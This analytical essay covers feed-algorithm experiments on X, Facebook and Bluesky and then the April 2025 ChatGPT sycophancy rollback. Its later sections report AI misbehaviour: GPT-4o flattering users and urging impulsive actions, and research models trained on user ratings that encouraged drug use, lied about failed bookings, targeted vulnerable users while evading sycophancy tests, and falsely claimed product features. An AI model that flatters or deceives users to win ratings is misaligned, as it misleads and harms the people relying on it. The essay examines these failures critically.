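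The survey company YouGov recruited people who used X at least several times a month. Of these, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers assigned everyone to a feed at random, whichever they had been using, and 4,965 people completed surveys before and after. This produced four groups:

| | Assigned to the algorithmic feed | Assigned to the chronological feed |
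|---|---|---|
| Started on the algorithmic feed | 1,918 stayed | 1,841 moved |
| Started on the chronological feed | 580 moved | 626 stayed |

Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their feed and returning for the second survey. About 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time. The figure was 89% in data from a browser extension that some of them installed.

### Moving one way changed people, moving back did not

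The researchers compared users who were moved to the other feed with users who started on the same feed and stayed there. The table gives the differences, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Moved to the algorithmic feed | Moved to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative political priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
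| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first five figures in the middle column of the table are statistically significant. Sample size doesn't explain the difference between the columns. About three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed, so an effect of the same size was easier to detect among them.

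A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who moved to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. In *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, says that such effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared within seven weeks, whereas many people have used algorithmic feeds for years.

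### The accounts people kept following

The browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's two feeds. The algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological one and 27% more from political activists. It also had 20% more conservative posts, but only 3% more liberal ones.

Some people who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow the conservative activists they saw there. By the end, 11.7% of those who moved followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm promoted liberal activists too, but participants did not follow more of them. In T-invariant's interview *Social Networks*, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers, takes this as an indirect sign that right-wing posts held people's attention better. The experiment could not show whether X also favoured such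 posts on purpose.

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so following more accounts changes the feed. Gauthier and colleagues found 60% more posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of users they had moved to the algorithm than in the feeds of users who had stayed on the chronological setting. A user who switched back would therefore see a different mix of posts than before, even though the ranking policy, newest first, was the same.

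This would also explain why moving people off the algorithmic feed had so little effect. They had probably used it for a long time and already followed the accounts it had shown them, so those accounts stayed in their feeds. Zhuravskaya and her colleagues call this a "ratchet effect".

The evidence for the ratchet is incomplete, however. Nobody in the experiment moved to the algorithm and then back, and participants answered the final survey while still on their assigned feeds. The new accounts they followed would clearly affect a later chronological feed, but their new opinions might have faded. T-invariant overstates the evidence when it describes the shift as irreversible. Zhuravskaya says in the same interview that the researchers can't tell how long the shift lasts.

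The two starting groups also differed. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences left the results much the same, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could have influenced both which feed people chose and how they reacted to the other.

The researchers assigned the feeds, so switching to the chronological feed might do more for people who choose it than it did for these participants. Someone who leaves the algorithmic feed because she is sick of political posts may also unfollow a few activists, which she has no particular reason to do if she leaves because a survey company is paying her $2.50.

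### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

An earlier experiment by Guess and colleagues tested only the move away from the algorithm. During the 2020 US election, they worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and compared them with others who kept the usual one. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and liked and commented less. On Facebook, they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. After about three months, the researchers found no significant differences in polarization, knowledge of the election or political participation.

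Switching the algorithm on affected users' politics in the X experiment, but switching it off did not. The lack of a political effect when Facebook's algorithm was switched off may therefore not mean that feed algorithms don't affect people's politics. If Facebook's algorithm had influenced whom people followed, three months without it might not have undone that influence.

Another possible explanation, Iyer notes, is that the participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which could affect what they passed on. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* adds that algorithms may change what people write by rewarding some kinds of posts. A user who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who hope to do well in the algorithmic one, which limits what she can achieve by choosing a policy only for herself.

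The drop in time spent is also hard to interpret. One commentator quoted by Tech Policy Press concluded that a chronological feed is not a reasonable alternative, partly because users liked its content less. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people may spend less time on a feed because it no longer keeps them scrolling against their will. Northwestern University (2026) reports that in a later experiment on Bluesky, chronological feeds exposed people to less contentious content and still gave them a positive experience.

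Both experiments also took place in particular periods. The political scientist Kevin Munger doubts that the 2020 election was a good setting for learning about other times. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled a chronological feed month by month and found that it reduced engagement on average but increased it in about a third of the months. X's algorithm also keeps changing. In July 2026, for example, X began giving more prominence to replies from people a user follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*).

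In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), outside researchers called the X experiment rigorous but said that an algorithm might favour different politics in another country. One of them also noted that the experiment does not show how feeds affect people who are new to X. New users would not have a list of followed accounts, so their first feed might influence them more.

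### Judging a feed after it has had an effect

A user who tries both feeds before choosing one may judge them by standards that the trial helped to form. Suppose a woman who has always used the chronological feed tries the algorithmic one for seven weeks. By the end she may follow several activists and agree with them somewhat more than she did, and a feed full of their posts may suit her better than it would have at the start. Ashton and Franklin raised this possibility for recommender systems in general, and the X experiment makes it more concrete.

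The experiment doesn't quite show that using a feed changes how people judge it. Gauthier and colleagues measured participants' views on Trump and Ukraine, not their views on the feed. They also don't report which feed participants used once the payments stopped, although these people would have been well placed to compare the two. The changes in opinion were small on average, so most people could probably still judge a feed sensibly after seven weeks.

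X could partly solve this problem by saving a user's list of followed accounts before a trial and offering to restore it afterwards. Restoring the list would bring her feed much closer to what it was before. She might decline, because she may be glad to have found some of the new accounts. X cannot restore her earlier opinions, and she may see no need to return to them.

Feedback on single posts has the same problem because, as *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes, algorithms adapt to people's behaviour while people repeat whatever the algorithms reward. Even the lasting change on X came from small decisions, since each person who followed an activist was reacting to one account rather than choosing a feed.

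The problem is much harder to notice with single posts, though. If the software adds a few more activists' posts each week, the user has no occasion to compare the new feed with the old one. Her clicks can't show what she would have clicked on otherwise. Gauthier and colleagues could detect the change only because they had a second group on a different policy. Someone who switches feeds knows when she did it and can ask what has changed since. Her judgement may still be wrong, but she or a researcher can check it.

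Immediate reactions to posts can also suggest lasting effects that don't occur. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users reported how individual posts made them feel about their political opponents. Posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm tended to leave them with a more negative view than posts from a chronological feed. But in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, seven weeks on the algorithmic feed had no measurable effect on how much participants disliked the other party.

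### What a default shows about preference

The 76% of participants who started on the algorithmic feed did not necessarily prefer it, because many people never change a default, as on MovieLens. But when asked, Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, although the heaviest social media users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. The poll covers social media in general, and people may say they prefer a chronological feed without having used one lately.

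If a payment of $2.50 was enough to keep most participants on an assigned feed for seven weeks, many of them can't have cared very much which one they had. People with strong feelings may have declined to take part, but weak preferences would help explain why so many users keep whichever feed a platform gives them.

The best evidence on how defaults work comes from search engines. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop internet users for *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google. They asked one group to choose a default search engine and guided them through the settings. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group chose Bing. Taken alone, this would suggest that the default matched what people wanted.

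The researchers offered a second group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users accepted. When the researchers then asked them to choose freely, 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. That is about 19% of everyone who received the offer, compared with 1.2% of those who chose without trying Bing first. In the exit survey, two-thirds of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected.

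A third group received $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no instructions afterwards. Two months later, 46% of those who accepted were still using it. Of the people who kept using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to. So people can stay with a default through inattention or because they haven't found out what the alternative is like, and asking everyone to choose addresses only the inattention.

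Allcott and colleagues therefore consider making Bing the default for a while and asking people to choose afterwards. A platform could do the same with feeds, since people who choose without a trial may not know what they are rejecting. But judging by the results from X, a trial of a feed may also change people in ways that have nothing to do with learning which feed is better. It may change their political opinions, for example, which two weeks of Bing probably would not. For existing users of an algorithmic feed, a trial of the chronological one looks fairly safe, since moving to it had little effect on users. A trial in the other direction needs more care, and users should probably be able to restore the list of accounts they followed before.

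X has not kept its two feeds stable enough for such a comparison. In January 2023, before the experiment, it made "For you" the default, but after people objected it went back to opening on whichever feed the user had last viewed, according to Fortune (2023). Net Influencer reports that X later resumed opening on "For you" regardless. This is much like the resets that a Dutch court has forbidden on Meta's platforms. X also changed "Following", which its AI model, Grok, now ranks by predicted engagement and relevance unless the user asks for chronological order, Social Media Today reports. NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X* reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, pointed out that the unfiltered version was still available. But people who had picked "Following" to see the newest posts first now had to find another setting to keep that order.

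## Less divisive feeds: whether users would choose them

People usually choose the feed they expect to like better. Their choice also affects others, because a feed influences which posts they share, how they treat people who disagree with them, and what kinds of posts get an audience. Users could therefore all end up worse off even if each one chooses the feed that is best for them.

### When everyone's best choice is bad for everyone

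Suppose every user enjoys a divisive feed 1 point more than a calm one, but people who use the divisive feed make the network nastier for everyone else. A user loses 3 points if half of the others use the divisive feed, and 6 points if all of them do.

| | Nobody else uses the divisive feed | Half of the others use it | All the others use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She uses the calm feed | 10 | 7 | 4 |
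| She uses the divisive feed | 11 | 8 | 5 |

Whatever the others do, the divisive feed is worth 1 point more to her, so she chooses it. If everyone reasons this way, everyone gets 5 points instead of the 10 they would have had if they had all used the calm feed. Economists call a harm that falls on other people an externality. On a network of 1,001 people, her use of the divisive feed takes only 0.006 points from each of the others, which nobody would notice, but the total harm is 6 points and she gains only 1.

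Choosing a whole policy instead of reacting to single posts doesn't solve this problem. The woman in the table would choose the divisive feed even if she knew both feeds well and felt no temptation, because it is better for her given what everyone else is doing.

But the numbers in the table are invented. Real feeds resemble the table only if people prefer the divisive feed and it harms others more than it benefits those who choose it.

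### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test of less divisive feeds so far ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared five alternative rankings with the ordinary ones on Facebook, Reddit and X. They chose three of the five through a competition among researchers. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that sent the text of the first few dozen posts on a page to the study's server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. Each participant was randomly assigned one ranking for all three platforms for up to six months, and a control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

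One of the new rankings only reordered posts and comments. It used classifiers from Jigsaw, the Google unit whose work MySky's constructiveness score also builds on, and followed the formula

score = bridging − ½ persuasion − ½ toxicity

Here bridging is an average of qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, while the other two terms cover things like insults, scapegoating and moral outrage. A thoughtful post with values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 would score 0.45, and a furious one with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 would score −0.25. The formula leaves out how likely the user is to click, though the platform's own algorithm had already selected the posts. On average, a post moved by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

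Another ranking left the existing posts alone and added news from 95 outlets that two rating services considered reliable. It gave half the weight to moderate outlets and a quarter each to left-leaning and right-leaning ones. It personalized the selection by picking news posts that resembled what the platform had recently shown the participant. News could make up at most 15% of the posts she saw in a day.

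The main outcome was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Across all five rankings it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the gap between feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. That gap has been growing by roughly 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

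This was one of ten main outcomes and was only just statistically significant, so on its own it would be fairly weak evidence. But the estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction, and a separate experiment had a similar result. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rerank people's feeds on X as they loaded. Moving hostile political posts down for ten days narrowed the gap by 2.1 points.

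The new rankings hardly changed how long people spent on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

### What the less divisive rankings cost their users

Participants' reported experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. This matters for the payoff table, because it suggests that a less divisive feed may indeed be a little worse for the person who uses it. But the average conceals a difference between the rankings:

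| Ranking | Affective polarization | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | −0.042 | No significant change |
| Added news | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Political posts replaced with ones that challenge party stereotypes | No significant change | −0.064 |
| All five rankings together | −0.027 | −0.038 |

The first two rankings reduced polarization by about the same amount, but only the added news clearly made people's experience worse. A user choosing for herself might turn down the news and accept the reordering. If so, the dilemma in the table depends on the particular design, and calmer feeds don't have to involve it. The reordering could still have made the experience slightly worse, though, even if the effect wasn't statistically significant.

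The experience score combines users' answers about whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. It also doesn't measure which feed they want, because a person who reads about a war in her feed may report a negative experience and still be glad she knows about it.

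We learn much less from the experiment about the harm to other people. As in the 2020 Facebook experiment, most of each participant's contacts still had ordinary feeds. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because less polarized users would pass on less polarizing posts and writers would adapt to the new ranking. Both effects seem plausible, but this experiment could not measure either. The fall in polarization may benefit others, since someone who feels less hostile to the other party may treat its supporters better. The participants' answers about empathy and violence do not yet show this.

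### A Bluesky feed that turns down the loudest accounts

A second experiment around the same election provides evidence on enjoyment. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky. For eight weeks, each participant had one of three custom feeds as a default: chronological, engagement-maximising, or a new type that the researchers called "diversified extremity".

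The new feed ranked non-political posts by predicted engagement, like the second feed. It moved constructive political posts up, and moved political posts down if they were toxic or came from accounts that had posted more than five times that day. William Brady, who led the study, told Kellogg Insight (*Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?*, 2026) that the team wasn't making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". That fits the rule on frequent posters, but penalizing toxic posts is a decision about content. Users who would accept the first rule might object to the second, so they would have to be told about both to make a fair choice.

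After the election, people with the engagement-based feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological one. They also saw more moral outrage and more toxic posts. The new feed had less of all three than the engagement-based feed.

It also contained slightly fewer constructive posts, even though it was designed to promote them. Brady and colleagues give two reasons. Accounts that post very often write many toxic posts and many constructive ones, so limiting those accounts removed some of both. About a tenth of constructive posts also expressed outrage, and the engagement-based feed spread those widely. Users who chose the new feed because its description promised more constructive posts would have got fewer of them.

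The feeds also affected what people believed about each other. Compared with people who had the chronological feed, those with the engagement-based feed thought that people in their network disliked the other party more. But they also thought that others were less tolerant of toxic political posts, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Brady's explanation is that they saw the arguments such posts start and concluded that many people disapproved.

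Before the election, people with the engagement-based feed had more toxic political content in their feeds than people with the chronological feed did, but their estimate of its share on Bluesky was 3.75 points lower. They were asked about Bluesky as a whole, so this doesn't quite show that they misjudged their own feeds. Still, someone who wants a less toxic feed may have trouble telling which feed that is by using them.

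Northwestern University reports that after the election, people with the new feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. They were no more likely to drop out and logged in about as often, though the login rate is weak evidence of satisfaction because the researchers required everyone to log in twice a day. According to the peer review file, Brady and colleagues concluded that the supposed trade-off between removing negative content and satisfying users "may be overstated". Their result supports that cautious wording, though the difference in enjoyment appeared only after the election, on a platform with mostly left-leaning users.

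If users enjoy the calm feed at least as much as the divisive one, the payoff table changes. Suppose the divisive feed is worth half a point less to its user instead of 1 point more. She is then better off choosing the calm feed whatever other people do, and her choice also helps everyone else. The remaining obstacles would be ordinary ones, such as not knowing that the calm feed exists or never getting round to switching.

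### Nobody chose these feeds

In all these experiments, the researchers assigned the feeds. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge didn't know which ranking they had, and Brady and colleagues told their participants only that they might or might not notice a difference. So the results show how people fared with a less divisive feed, which may not predict whether they would choose it. A user who reads that a feed "reduces toxicity" might welcome it or suspect that somebody wants to hide her side's arguments.

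Dropout rates are the closest measure of what users thought of the feeds. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people with the new rankings completed the later surveys at about the same rate as the control group. This suggests that few found the new rankings unbearable, but people who barely noticed a change had no reason to drop out because of it.

An earlier experiment by Levy, which Stray and colleagues discuss, gave people more of a choice. Levy asked people to subscribe to news outlets that leaned against their own politics, and the gap between their feelings about the two parties narrowed by 0.96 points. Participants decided whether to subscribe, but they might never have thought of it if a researcher hadn't asked. MySky's users chose it themselves, but they are a small and probably unusual group.

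Brady and colleagues promised participants that they could keep using their feed after the study ended, which gave the researchers a good opportunity to measure what share of each group was still using its feed a month later. That share would be much better evidence of preference than an enjoyment score. Comparing the groups is essential, because many people would keep any feed out of habit.

### Making the calm feed the default

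Even if people slightly prefer the divisive feed, they may not bother to switch to it. In the table, the divisive feed is worth only 1 point more to its user, so nobody switches if finding it and changing the setting feels like 2 points' worth of trouble. Each user then stays at 10 points if the network starts everyone on the calm feed, and at 5 if it starts everyone on the divisive one. This inertia makes defaults poor evidence of preference, but with a calm default it would also keep people from making one another worse off.

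The default can still help if some users leave it. If 10% of users like the divisive feed enough to switch, the others lose 0.6 points each and still have 9.4, far more than the 5 they would get if everyone used the divisive feed. People who strongly prefer that feed can have it, and the many with only a weak preference avoid harming each other by staying on the default.

This depends on the platform, which usually sets the default and profits from the time people spend there. The changes in use were small, which is encouraging. On X, where use rose, the company might gain from a less divisive ranking, and Stray and colleagues conclude that the economics don't rule out healthier algorithms. But half a minute a day per user matters to a company with hundreds of millions of users, and on Facebook use fell.

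A default also gives whoever sets it great influence over people who never chose it. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms designed to shift attitudes raise serious ethical and political questions. They say they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it. Some users would reject even that aim. A person who thinks the other party is dangerous may regard her coldness towards it as good judgement, and she wouldn't agree that a network with less of that coldness is worth 10 points to her.

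### Choosing a feed together

Users could also decide as a group. When the woman in the table chooses only for herself, the others' feeds stay as they are, and the divisive feed wins by 1 point. When she votes on a feed for everyone, the calm feed wins by 10 points to 5. She could sensibly vote for the calm feed and still use the divisive one if the vote failed. This wouldn't be hypocritical, because the vote would change everyone's feed, not just hers.

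The vote achieves little if everyone can opt out without effort, since each person still gains a point by leaving. It has to bind people or at least set a default that takes some effort to change. A binding vote takes away the individual choice that Masnick, Wolfram and Fukuyama wanted to give users, so a default chosen by vote looks like the better compromise. It also answers part of the objection to defaults, because the people who live with the default would have chosen it.

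A simple majority could still impose its own idea of what is divisive. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and on a network with the same mix they could outvote everyone else. A network could help prevent this by adopting a new default feed only if most people in each party supported it. One of the challenge's five rankings applied a similar rule to individual posts. It replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would find valuable. The model scored each post from 1 to 5 for an average Democrat and for an average Republican, and a post qualified only if both scores were at least 3.

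This ranking used a model's predictions of what each side would like, not users' votes. The researchers didn't systematically check those predictions. The ranking had no significant effect on polarization and, unlike the other four, reduced the time people spent on X. So posts that both sides are predicted to like may neither reduce polarization nor hold people's attention, and asking users might produce a different feed.

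Researchers could test all this without a large platform's permission. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains how outsiders can change the ranking on open networks such as Bluesky and study real users there. Once people had tried two feeds, researchers could ask which they want for themselves and which they want as the default for everyone. If the answers mostly agreed, individual choice would probably be enough. If many people chose the divisive feed for themselves and the calm one for everyone, that would be the situation the table describes. To measure the harm to others, researchers would have to switch whole communities to a new feed at once and compare them with communities that kept their old feeds.

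## ChatGPT in April 2025: ratings of single answers and a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT and began withdrawing it four days later because it flattered its users. The company had trained it partly on users' ratings of single answers. A language model trained on such ratings can learn to write whatever users rate highly, whereas a feed trained on them can only choose among existing posts.

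### How ratings of answers train a model

A language model first learns to predict text, and then to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Next, people compare pairs of answers or rate single ones, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

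For pairs of answers, developers usually assume that

chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

where r is the score that the reward model has to learn. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when training raises r while keeping the assistant close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes.

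A slight bias among raters can therefore have a large effect. Suppose they prefer a flattering answer to a candid one in 55% of comparisons, and the original model flatters 20% of the time. If all flattering answers get one score and all candid answers get another, the trained model flatters 65% of the time at β = 10 and 93% of the time at β = 20. A model that never flattered would not change, because this training only makes existing behaviour more or less common. Shapira and colleagues often found that agreeing with a user's false belief and correcting it received different scores, and these differences shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

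A thumbs-up in ChatGPT rates one answer without comparing it to another. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings. He finds the reason for a thumbs-down obvious, usually frustration, but has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up. If those users especially enjoy praise, training on their ratings will make ChatGPT praise everyone.

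### The update and its withdrawal

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift.

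*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, is more definite. It reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, but the hedged explanation seems safer. Separating the causes would require comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the thumbs data, and OpenAI does not seem to have published such a comparison.

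OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it "has potential". According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

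The restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates, but the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. That version remained the default until August.

### Praise that means nothing

Users can like each flattering answer and still object to an assistant that always flatters them. Suppose half of the business ideas users bring to an assistant are good. A candid assistant praises 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones, so a user who receives praise can be 90% sure that her idea is good. A flattering assistant praises every idea, so after its praise she can still be only 50% sure. Both assistants might send her the same answer, and she might give it a thumbs-up either way.

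The answer is worth less from the flattering assistant because that assistant would also have praised a bad idea. This breaks the condition that a policy's worth is the sum of fixed scores for its outputs. The question about the soggy cereal café was a sensible test for the same reason. The user already knew the idea was bad, so the praise showed that the policy would praise a bad idea, which praise for a plausible idea could not have shown.

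The public reaction doesn't show that most users wanted the update withdrawn. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and many others may have liked the new model or not noticed a difference. Some people later became attached to GPT-4o and objected when OpenAI replaced it. The complaints also followed an abrupt change, and a gradual drift may have been harder to notice, as with feeds. Altman thought the March version was too flattering as well, but it caused much less of an outcry.

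### The A/B tests

OpenAI had compared whole models before the launch. Several candidates for the April update had scored well on intelligence and safety, and OpenAI ran A/B tests on a handful of them, giving each to some users and comparing those users with people who still had the old model. One that employees called HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

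OpenAI compared policies, but largely by adding up reactions to outputs. The measures it lists are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. The average rating of a model's answers estimates E[r], the expected score of a single answer. If people rate flattering answers higher, they do so in the test as well as in training, so the test can't detect the mistake. Using many testers only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

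Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that each visit is a considered choice and that people know what a visit is worth to them. Under those assumptions, the return rate should have been more informative. But the second assumption can fail. A man whom ChatGPT has wrongly convinced that his business plan is brilliant may return every day after careful thought, because he overestimates how useful ChatGPT is.

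Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent a lot of time with the model, were less impressed and felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that could have confirmed the suspicion, and the company launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

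The testers and the users in the A/B test both tried the whole model, but the testers judged whether it behaved as OpenAI wanted an assistant to behave, while the users mostly reacted to the answer on the screen. OpenAI could have asked the users, after several weeks, which version they wanted to keep and whether they had regretted following the model's advice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days after the launch, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

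A/B tests can also make a model more flattering without any training on ratings. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* points out that a company which keeps an update to its model only if it improves user retention in effect trains the model to retain users. Each test works like one step of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the update passes and 0 if it fails. Lambert doubts that companies are trying to train for retention, because people who train models' behaviour told him it was not a concern. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. If the people who choose among finished models look at retention, they can select for it even if the people who train the models don't consider it.

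### Experiments with users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published six months before the incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already been given ordinary safety training, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use in simulated users who wanted encouragement. It also learned to claim that a flight booking had succeeded when it had failed.

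In another experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character, and treated the other 98% properly. Standard tests for sycophancy showed no difference between this model and the original. This is a problem for judging policies as well as outputs, because an A/B test that averages over all users would show only that most found the model acceptable and a few loved it.

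Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of travelling. All of these experiments used simulated users, who might be easier to exploit than real ones.

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations between users and Anthropic's assistant Claude. They used a language model to find conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a break-up message. These conversations had a higher-than-average share of thumbs-up ratings.

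The ratings applied to whole conversations, so asking people to judge more than a single answer did not solve the problem. Time seems to have mattered more. When a conversation showed signs that a user had already acted on Claude's words or moral verdicts against their own values, the share of positive ratings was below average. Many of these users expressed regret, for instance about a message that no longer sounded like them. But users who had come to believe something false still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The study is observational, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

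A reward model need not share the bias of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such behaviour, and selected answers with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Stronger selection neither reduced the rate of harmful answers nor raised it much. This fits OpenAI's explanation that another signal had been limiting sycophancy, although Anthropic's reward model may be quite different from OpenAI's. Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

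### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

People's preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

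One of the models, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the time before preference training, 81.8% after it, and 93.5% after further training on tasks with checkable answers. People's taste for flattery would not explain the second, larger rise. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data is more to blame, and that developers should address sycophancy from the start.

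Such scores are hard to interpret, however. One of the three measures counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this kind of measure doesn't separate how strongly the objection moves the model from how firmly the model held its answer, and that later stages of training mostly change the firmness. The preference stage in Yang and colleagues' models also used pairs of answers, not thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the models' own users. Their results therefore don't rule out OpenAI's explanation. GPT-4o could have acquired most of its sycophancy earlier, and the ratings could still have increased it beyond what users would tolerate.

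### Asking again after the consequences

If people misjudge an answer because they don't yet know what will come of it, a developer can ask them later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. For example, a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution can learn about three products only by asking the assistant. If it falsely claims that one has 8K, she leaves happy but is disappointed when the television arrives. Her rating at the end of the chat depends on how well she expects the purchase to turn out, so the assistant can raise the rating by making her too optimistic.

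Liang and colleagues trained one version of the assistant on ratings given right after the chat, and another on ratings given after a simulation showed what happened next. A language model supplied both sets of ratings. The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 real people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. Buyers also decided whether to keep the item, and the researchers used these decisions to calculate the regret rate.

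| Assistant trained on | Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
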